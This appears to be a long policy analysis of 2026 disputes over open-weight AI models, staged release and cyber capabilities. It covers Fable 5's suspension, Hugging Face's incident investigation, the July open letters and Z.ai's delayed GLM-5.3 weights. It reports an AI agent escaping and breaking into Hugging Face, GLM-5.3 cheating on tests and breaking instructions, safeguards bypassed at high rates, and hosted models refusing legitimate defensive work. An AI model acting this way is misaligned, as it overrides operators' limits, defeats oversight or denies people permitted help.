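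Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details. Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials how to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this method had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, but argued that this standard would stop nearly all new models from the leading developers. It had just lost its best products and so had reason to play the problem down, but it admitted that no developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass.

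The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while Anthropic's customers were cut off. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, explains why the reported dates differ. Paying subscribers got the model on 13 June, the day after the directive, and everyone could download the weights on 16 June, the date CAISI gives. Z.ai published them under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Z.ai could not have trained such a model in response to the directive, though it might have timed the release to follow it.

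The timing impressed developers because one company had just lost its best models overnight, and nobody could take GLM-5.2 away from people who had downloaded it. Prominent people in Silicon Valley praised the Chinese model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for cutting one another off. GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos in cybersecurity, but many developers wanted it for programming, and some thought it was nearly as good at that as the best models still on sale.

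### Hugging Face's closed models refuse

In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. To reconstruct what had happened, Hugging Face staff first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked it because it contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

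Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that running the model in-house kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. The disclosure advises defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

Hugging Face wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but others used it as one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited the case and saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GovAI describes this kind of pressure to lower standards.

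The episode is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can stop a legitimate investigation, and that having the weights can solve the problem. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, because the model that refused, Fable 5, was publicly available. Anthropic could prevent many such refusals by approving defenders in advance. In October it expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks. But someone responding to a break-in has no time to apply, and approval does not help an organisation that cannot send its data outside.

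### Months of patching, or defenders left out

The case for the delay rests on the repairs partners made. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A small business without access to Mythos still benefits from these fixes because it installs the same browser as everyone else.

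Volunteers who maintain open-source software could not keep up with Anthropic's reports. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, or about one in seven, and Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it still had to report. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic's policy gave maintainers 90 days before publication, so the proportion would have risen. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, and a patch protects users only after they install it.

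The extra months therefore helped only as much as maintainers could use them. Companies repaired their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security service patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. This supports the delay, which gave people time to make repairs, but weakens the case for restricting the strongest model, because they could do much of the work with a weaker one.

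Critics thought the restriction mainly hurt defenders. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, pointed out that attackers who used hosted models had to create false accounts and risk leaving a record, whereas they could run GLM-5.2 unseen on eight data-centre chips. Defenders, meanwhile, had lost a model whose maker watched for misuse around the clock. Saxe wanted as many defenders as possible to have the best models, even if some attackers also gained access.

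This objection has some force. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. Its partners could repair widely used products, but a small hospital or town council still had to check its own settings and any custom software.

Saxe's alternative depends on attackers having little to gain from a better hosted model once they have an open one. In June they still had a good deal to gain, because open models were much worse at writing exploits. Wider hosted access would have helped small defenders, but attackers who bypassed the safeguards would have gained a capability they could not yet download. By November they could download it, so denying defenders access made much less sense.

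In April, before any of this, Lambert had called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing". He thought it was too early to stop open development, partly because strong open models let outsiders judge the danger for themselves. He also asked how much people could fix in a few months of private access, and what nobody would ever fix. He was less confident when he returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a run of critical vulnerabilities in October.

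## The open letters of July 2026 and the replies to them

Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a political dispute in Washington before its weights were available to download. On 22 July 2026, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, President Trump's science adviser accused Moonshot of secretly copying from Anthropic's Fable to build the model, which Moonshot denied. Officials were also considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Three public statements followed between 24 and 28 July. A group of companies asked the government not to restrict open weights, Anthropic explained its position after declining to join them, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow AI development.

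### The companies' letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. They argued that open weights widen access, because a hospital or start-up can adapt an advanced model without paying to train one. They expected more competition among model developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and they wanted customers to have more control, so that a business could keep its data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Few people disputed any of this, and Anthropic agreed with most of it.

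The signatories' claims about security were more contentious. They argued that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face had just provided a good example when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company after closed models refused to help. The signatories also argued that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. This argument is weaker, because finding a fault does not fix the copies already in use.

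The signatories admitted that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. This is hard to reconcile with their call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a government waits until a model has done demonstrable harm, the weights will already be on thousands of machines, and a new rule can only affect later models.

They asked the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools. They also asked it to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but did not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They did not ask developers to publish quickly, so a company that spent three months testing a model before publishing it could sign the letter in good faith. OpenAI, which had twice delayed gpt-oss, signed within two days.

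### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its position on 27 July under the name of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

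Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government would build the strongest models and use them for war or repression. Whether the weights are public makes no difference to that danger. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, where he thought open weights might be riskier because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed.

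In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a hosted model and trains its own model on the answers so that it responds in a similar way. Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way in 2023. Amodei objected to companies doing it on an industrial scale. He argued that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers get within a few months of American ones despite having fewer chips.

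The companies' letter defended distillation as an ordinary technique and asked for narrow laws against unlawful copying. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the only surprising part of the letter. Critics also thought Anthropic was in a poor position to complain. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

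It is unclear how much distillation helped Kimi K3. Lambert thought it contributed little, if anything. Zvi Mowshowitz was more suspicious, and in *On Kimi K3* he collected reports that the model sometimes claimed to be Claude. If distillation helps a great deal, it creates a problem for staged release, because a developer that offers hosted access first to keep control also supplies answers a rival can use to build an open substitute. Preventing distillation might lengthen the developer's head start more than any rule about publishing weights.

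Some readers doubted that Anthropic's position was as friendly to open models as it sounded. The blogger dsebastien pointed out in *Anthropic's position on open-weights models (2026)* that each of its three proposals would restrict open developers. This is true in practice because the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that want more chips. Scott Alexander called the statement ambiguous in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten. Amodei had praised open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had them by November.

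### Whether openness helps defenders

Amodei rejected the companies' assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. The companies had written about cybersecurity and did not mention biology, so both claims could be true in their own domains.

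The difference is one of timing. Suppose defenders start work when the first closed model gains a dangerous ability, and attackers start when they can download an open model that has it:

> time exposed = time to build the defence − head start − time to build the attack

Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders have a six-month head start before a model's weights are published. If software companies need three months to write and install patches, and attackers need one month after publication to prepare, the defenders finish four months early. If a vaccine takes 24 months and attackers need six, people are exposed for 12 months. A delay of a few months can therefore help a lot in cybersecurity and do little in biology. To close the gap in the vaccine case, the developer would have to hold the weights back for 18 months, which is close to not publishing them at all.

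Amodei wanted tests to settle such questions. Tests can show whether a model helps people make a weapon, but not how long a country would take to respond to that weapon.

Alexander also worries about advanced AI, but he opposed campaigning for a ban before any harm occurs. He expected misuse to start small, with costly hacks or a slightly deadlier anthrax letter, and governments to react strongly once it did. He admitted that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. Another weakness in his argument is that a government reacting to the first attack could block later models but could not recall the one the attackers had used.

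### Whether testing can bind developers who publish weights

Amodei thought mandatory testing was close to a consensus, but people meant different things by testing. The companies' letter supported "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" but did not propose that a bad result should stop a release. Anthropic had gone further in June. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

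Such a law could bind an American developer like Thinking Machines, because the government could fine the company before it released the weights. American regulators have no direct control over a Chinese developer's release, and a penalty based on revenue would do little to deter a company that gives its model away and earns little in the United States. Testing without legal force had not changed the release of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published on schedule.

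Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global, with even the Chinese government taking part. He thought it might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because they threaten China too. But on 17 July President Xi Jinping had publicly endorsed open-source AI. Lambert took this as a sign that Chinese officials saw no serious risk in current models. Mowshowitz agreed that they did not yet see a serious risk, but expected them to impose strict controls as soon as they did.

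Until China takes part, mandatory testing in the United States would mostly delay American open models. The delay would add little safety as long as people could download a stronger Chinese model instead, and it would support the companies' warning that restrictions drive innovation overseas. The case for testing would be stronger if an American developer were about to publish the world's most capable open model, but none was in July 2026.

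### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. Its signatories worked at AI companies and wrote that those companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society might then need time to catch up, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and rules for slowing automated AI development if necessary. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, they did not ask anyone to stop.

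The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman. Two other signatories had taken opposite sides in earlier disputes about release. Jack Clark had defended OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, while Leo Gao, who by then worked at OpenAI, had co-founded EleutherAI to rebuild GPT-3 in the open. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Gao as saying that developers had to slow down together because none would stop alone.

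Other signatories were more cautious in their comments, which the programmer akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day the statement appeared. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan made in advance to one improvised in a crisis. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work into private systems, which would "slow access without slowing the frontier". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, complained that the statement played down the chance of AI destroying civilisation.

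The employees' proposal would affect open developers, although they did not mention open weights. Suppose the best open models are six months behind the best closed ones. If closed developers stop for three months and open developers continue at the same speed, the gap falls to three months, and defenders have half as long to prepare for each new ability. The gap would shrink less if open developers depend heavily on distilling newer closed models, since they would have fewer to learn from. Either way, a slowdown that left out the developers of strong open models would reduce the time that staged release gives defenders to prepare.

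### Who signed, and what they sell

Both lists grew quickly, so a count needs a date.

| Statement | Date in 2026 | Signatories | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | 24 July | 25 organisations | Nvidia |
| | About 29 July | 77 | Fierce Network |
| | 2 August | 235 | Willison |
| | 3 August | More than 270 | Microsoft |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July | 1,134 people | akrolsmir |
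| | 29 July | 1,224 | Mowshowitz |
| | 2 August | 1,324 | Willison |

Almost half of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day worked at Anthropic. First-day signatories made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, compared with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

Many of the companies that signed the first letter stood to gain from it. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) added that these customers, unlike Google and Amazon, have no chips of their own design to use instead. The model developers among the first 25 signatories already published weights. One of the site's readers suggested that Nvidia show good faith by opening its own software, which it keeps closed to the disadvantage of rival chip makers.

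Anthropic had the opposite interest. It sells hosted access and was preparing to go public, and Moonshot had allegedly copied from it. But OpenAI and Google also earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, and both signed the letter over the weekend of 25 July. They gave up little by signing, since the letter committed them to nothing and both already published some open models. A company's business is therefore an imperfect guide to its position, and neither side's interests show that its argument is wrong.

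Nearly 200 start-ups had sent the Trump administration their own letter that week. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, they asked it not to cut off access to Chinese open models and warned that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business. They too were protecting their businesses, but they knew better than most how losing the models would affect them.

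### Dean Ball's argument about investment

A few days before the letters, Dean Ball argued that open weights slow AI down. Ball had worked on AI policy in the White House before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and was surprised that self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were so keen on them.

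Ball's reasoning was economic. A leading developer pays for its next model partly out of what it earns on the current one:

> money left for the next model = (price − cost of running the model) × amount sold

A developer that charges $50 for a job that costs $20 to run has $3,000 left after selling 100 jobs. If a free model forces the price down to $30, the developer has to sell 300 jobs to have the same amount left. Investors who expect this will also put in less money. Ball thought that in a world dominated by open weights, governments would end up paying for AI as a public service, which he described as "full AI communism".

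Several writers thought he had overstated the effect. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* pointed out that open-weight models still cost money to run, so free weights do not push the price to zero. Mowshowitz said that for a large share of his work, he would pay ten times as much for the best models. In *Open-source communism*, the blogger continuouswritting argued that customers pay for the tools and services around a model, and that Google and Microsoft had no trouble funding programming languages they gave away. That comparison is weak, because a programming language costs far less to develop than a leading AI model.

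Mowshowitz also noted that an open release lets other developers build on it and catch up faster. Lambert accepted Ball's economics but welcomed lower profits at the leading companies, which he thought would delay the most powerful models somewhat, spread existing ones more widely, and give society longer to deal with problems. If he is right, people who want AI to advance more slowly have a reason to support open weights. Ball himself signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

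Much of the reaction was less thoughtful. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the remark about deceleration "a stupid thing to say". Ball had predicted that the government would use vague warnings to scare large companies away from Chinese models, and others angrily treated this as a request from OpenAI. Within days, reports appeared that officials were considering something harsher. Ball replied that he had long defended open models and did not yet think the best ones were too dangerous to publish, but that they were getting close. He then said the hostility had made it impossible to keep posting quick analysis. People at closed companies may conclude that it is safer not to discuss restraint with open developers at all.

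### What developers said for themselves

Many makers of the tools that hobbyists use, including Ollama, LM Studio and Unsloth, had signed the companies' letter by 3 August, as had EleutherAI. A signature is weak evidence of what the programmers behind it think, and those who wrote at length had more mixed views.

Willison thought it reasonable to worry that the government would restrict open models on safety grounds, because it had just forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. But he understood why people were taking automated AI research more seriously. He mentioned that Anthropic's own model wrote 80% of its code, and that Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a small model built like itself.

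Lambert, whose company Interconnects AI signed the letter, came closest to defending a delay. He thought publishing the weights of Claude Mythos in July would have done relatively little harm. But because he expected later models to be more dangerous, he called it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for the strongest models to stay closed for several months before open ones matched them. He opposed heavy regulation, partly because he feared people would stop preparing if they believed a law had solved the problem.

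Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the open-source database Redis and writes as antirez, answered Amodei point by point. He believes AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open models the mildest of the risks. He argued that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading company while it tests a new model, much as OpenAI's agent had escaped and broken into Hugging Face. He added that a single employee could leak a closed model's weights, and that open models come out after testing and after similar models have been on sale for some time.

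That reassurance from Sanfilippo would no longer apply if an open developer took the lead and published immediately, so his argument supports a custom of waiting more than he may have intended. He was also concerned about open-source maintainers who had not been admitted to any company's security programme. They could not find all the flaws in their own code, he wrote, while attackers could get strong models or retrain open ones. Other maintainers received more reports from Anthropic than they could handle.

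Sanfilippo supported restraint but did not want Amodei to decide when to apply it. He proposed that an international safety organisation, recognised by governments, judge whether a model is safe enough. He also asked people to count the patients who might die if a slowdown delayed new medicines.

Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were harsher. According to dsebastien's summary of the thread, most critics thought Anthropic was using safety to protect an advantage that really came from its access to chips. Members of r/LocalLLaMA had suspected large developers of much the same thing during the debate over SB 1047.

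Hugging Face's main grievance was still that closed models refused to help with security work. Mowshowitz mentions a post by "clem", apparently the company's chief executive Clément Delangue, about Kimi K3 completing a defensive task that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused. Mowshowitz replied that a safeguard strict enough to catch nearly every attacker will inevitably block some defenders.

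Others were tired of the dispute. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides was keeping the discussion shallow. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) advised readers who did not make laws, chips or models to skip the arguments and read Kimi K3's technical report.

### From July to November

Some who had asked for a way to slow down soon argued that they needed one. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had already paused parts of its development after the Hugging Face break-in.

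Amodei called for a slowdown the same month. In November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing for leading developers and let the government block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

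These rules would apply mainly before a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, so they avoid much of July's argument about open and closed release. If a government can stop a dangerous model during training, it does not have to recall the model later. But the rules have the same weakness as mandatory testing. If American companies waited up to 90 days and Chinese developers did not, a single wait could considerably shrink an American lead of four to seven months.

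## GLM-5.3 in August 2026: weights held back for two weeks

One Chinese developer, Z.ai, did delay releasing a model's weights that summer. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. It announced their release two weeks later, on 28 August. Several groups have since tested what people can do with the model, so more evidence is available than after most earlier delays.

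### From announcement to download

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a model on tasks after it has learned from a huge amount of text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai had not meant the model to improve so much at exploiting them. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the ability "developed faster than we expected".

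Z.ai promised to release the weights in about two weeks, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Launch partners would get the model first, and Z.ai would then widen access. Only verified users would get the most sensitive security functions.

Reports differ on who had access to GLM-5.3 in the first days. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprinted WIRED article, describes a limited release to trusted partners, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a pay-as-you-go API. Both could be right if ordinary customers got the model without the sensitive functions.

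Z.ai described three layers of protection: training the model to reject malicious tasks, systems that screened risky requests, and systems that monitored the model's work. Only the training comes with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, had become popular on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that it was the developer. Z.ai seems to have published Flash's weights while still holding back the larger model's. OpenAI had also released the smaller versions of GPT-2 first.

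The large model's weights followed on schedule. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced that they were available to download on the evening of 28 August and described the two weeks as extra time for a safety evaluation.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying a release of weights on safety grounds before. The length of the delay was not unusual, since Moonshot had held back Kimi K3's weights for 11 days in July. Wagner saw Z.ai's explanation as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. His employer also worked with Z.ai, and the two published a risk-management framework together that November.

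### What the hacking scores measured

The model card compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and its main rivals on three security tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in two and six hours) | 29 / 39 | 36 / 70 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

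GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym made many headlines, but Z.ai's description of the benchmark as a test of "vulnerability discovery" is generous. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, explains that in each of the 1,507 tasks, the model has to produce an input that triggers a known bug. The result also depends on how much the testers reveal about the bug. One older OpenAI model's success rate rose from 3.45% to 17.12% as testers gave it more information.

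The other two tests matter more for judging the danger, because they measure whether the model can turn a flaw into an attack. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench but stayed well behind the closed models. On ExploitGym it solved 130 of 869 tasks, or 15%, in the longer period. Z.ai measured the periods in hours adjusted for how fast each model produces text.

Z.ai produced the scores for its own model, but it appears to have run ExploitBench fairly, since its figure for Kimi K3 matches the 32% that the British and American institutes had measured in July. It also took the sensible precaution of deleting each project's record of changes and blocking nearly all websites to keep the model from looking up answers. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes later tests by Irregular, the company that had also examined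 Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests it broke its instructions.

### A ledger of 2,436 flaws

Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws found with the help of its models in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel. The work began after the release of GLM-5.2, so not all of the flaws were found with GLM-5.3. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that more than ten security teams took part and were submitting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of the teams, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security company Qi An Xin.

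How much of this work the models did is unclear. When noze read the ledger on 18 August, one company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 1,364 of the flaws, or 56%, while a laboratory at Tsinghua had submitted 325 and one at Nankai 212. noze concluded that these were the results of a disclosure programme, not of a model.

The total may also shrink after full checking. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* calls the flaws verified, but 吕 writes only that the teams had removed duplicates and done a first screening. In one search described in the CyberGym paper, researchers started with 759 crashes and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

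On 18 August the ledger gave details of only 53 flaws. Z.ai and its partners had embargoed the other 2,383, about 98%, keeping the details secret while the software's makers worked on repairs. Some of those makers may already have had a patch. But people had found these flaws with Z.ai's own models, and in ten days anyone would be able to download the strongest of those models and search the same code.

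Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. It thought open-source developers and small security teams should have tools like Mythos too. Maintainers could ask Z.ai to scan their code with a model. Project Glasswing had left out most small projects, and this offer addresses that complaint, but not the one from maintainers who already had more reports than they could handle.

### A licence with one condition

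Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but it wrote a new licence for GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3*, written after the weights appeared, found that the text follows MIT's almost word for word but adds one condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use of the model if both of these are true:

- It sells other people access to models, to run or fine-tune them, and gives those customers meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data.
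- It and its affiliates have had more than $10 billion in revenue in any twelve consecutive months.

Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. The licence exempts both products that use the model inside a particular feature and services that only forward requests to someone else's servers.

For example, a cloud company with $50 billion in revenue would need the review to rent out GLM-5.3 to programmers. The same company would not need it if it sold only an accounting program that used GLM-5.3 to sort invoices. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would not need it either, even if it rented out the model to anyone with a credit card.

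The condition means that GLM-5.3 is not open source in the strict sense, because some companies need permission to use it. For nearly everyone else, the licence works like the MIT licence. It restricts far fewer people than BLOOM's licence, which prohibits everyone from certain uses.

The condition is an odd safety measure because it applies to the largest cloud companies, which have security staff and a reputation to protect, and so are more likely than a small host to notice a customer attacking somebody. They may serve more customers than anyone else, which is a reason to check them, but the condition doesn't require a review of careless start-ups or cover people who run the model privately. Z.ai may also have had a commercial motive, since the same companies could undercut its hosted service, though it cited only security in its published explanation.

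### Uptake and reactions

Volunteers made quantised versions within days. By 2 September, noze had counted 74,544 downloads of one set from Unsloth, whose tools are popular with hobbyists, compared with 94,403 for Z.ai's own files. The model's page on Hugging Face later listed 37 quantised versions and 410,074 downloads over the previous month. Many of these downloads were probably automatic or partial, since few people can store a file of several hundred gigabytes.

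The page listed only three fine-tuned versions. Shrinking a model of this size costs much less than retraining it. Even the smallest practical version needs 217 GB of memory, and Cornelißen (2026) called the hardware requirement brutal in *GLM-5.3*. Flash, which is less than half the size and has an ordinary MIT licence, had 441,348 downloads by 2 September, nearly five times as many as the larger model. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who had disputed Amodei's position in July, made one of the quantised copies of Flash.

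The delay seems to have annoyed few people. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported it without complaint and ended with a request for Z.ai to keep releasing new models. Developers were much angrier with OpenAI in 2019, but OpenAI had set no date for releasing GPT-2. Even then, Hugh Zhang wrote that a short delay with a firm date would be acceptable. Z.ai met both conditions and gave developers something to use in the meantime.

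The new licence also caused little trouble. noze advised Italian companies to note the condition in their compliance records and otherwise treat the licence like MIT. Some early users were more bothered by the model's refusals, which they found stricter than GLM-5.2's.

The best-known objection came from Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, a competitor that sells closed models. On 17 August he linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's customers and critics had reason to be sceptical, given its commercial interest and the fact that one of its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. DeepLearning.AI's article responded by citing July tests in which Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher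 than Kimi K3 on that test, so Kimi K3's failures could not show that Brockman was wrong about GLM-5.3.

### What two weeks can achieve

Z.ai said the wait was for testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. Two weeks is long enough for useful tests, since the British and American institutes took only a week to publish results on Kimi K3 in July. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the release. That was too late to affect the decision to publish, though the assessment could still inform people who already had the model.

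Anthropic reported on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time in its tests. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had long argued that closed models are easier to control, so the comparison serves its interests. A longer delay might not have helped much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, researchers recently found that no existing method makes an open model resist every kind of tampering.

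The wait also gave software companies time to repair flaws, which had been the main purpose of Anthropic's delay with Mythos. Whether two weeks is enough depends on who has to make the repairs. The table compares the 14 days with three time limits used in security work, assuming a flaw was reported on 14 August.

| Period | Length | Time left when Z.ai published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between Firefox or Chrome updates | 7 days | None |
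| CERT/CC's usual wait before it publishes a flaw | 45 days | 31 days |
| Anthropic's deadline for open-source maintainers | 90 days | 76 days |

The two longer periods are deadlines, and many maintainers finish sooner. Z.ai's partners had also found some of the flaws in June or July. Still, to deal with every flaw in the ledger by 28 August, software makers would have had to handle about 238 embargoed flaws a day from the 18th. Two weeks was enough for a browser company that already had a patch, but probably not for most of the projects on the list. Users would still have had to install the patches.

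Z.ai could probably have waited longer without another developer making the delay pointless. In mid-September, CAISI still judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Moonshot did not publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November, about when a 90-day hold would have ended. A 45-day hold, until 28 September, would therefore have delayed public access to weights this capable by another month. Z.ai could not have known this in August, when Chinese developers were releasing strong models every few weeks.

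Because the date was fixed, outsiders also cannot tell whether a bad result would have changed Z.ai's plans. The company said the release would follow its assessments, then published the weights on the day it had promised. Its steps resembled the policy Thinking Machines had published two weeks earlier, which also began with monitored access and vetted defenders, but Thinking Machines meant to decide each step on the evidence. Holding the weights back for two weeks probably cost Z.ai little, because customers could pay for hosted access and no other company could yet rent out the model more cheaply.

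### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos

Anthropic had a head start with Mythos, though it expected other developers to build similar models. In the company's report, Fasano and colleagues wrote that "those models have now arrived." They judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could use it too.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), which makes the two models look almost equal. If GLM-5.3 counts as a free substitute for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's delay kept such a model from the public for 143 days, from 7 April to 28 August. That is shorter than the 189 days OpenAI got with GPT-2.

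Other measurements showed GLM-5.3 further behind closed models. Barry placed it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. His index combines many tests, and a model can come close on one kind of task while trailing on the rest. AISI did not find an open-weight match for Mythos 5 until Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. The delay was therefore about five months for writing a single exploit and about seven for carrying out an entire break-in.

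### The patch gap

The best test of what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 came from Epoch AI in October. It concerned the patch gap, the time between when programmers publish a fix and when users receive it. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix before it reaches users. A skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack everyone who hasn't yet received the fix. This used to take so much time and expertise that few people tried.

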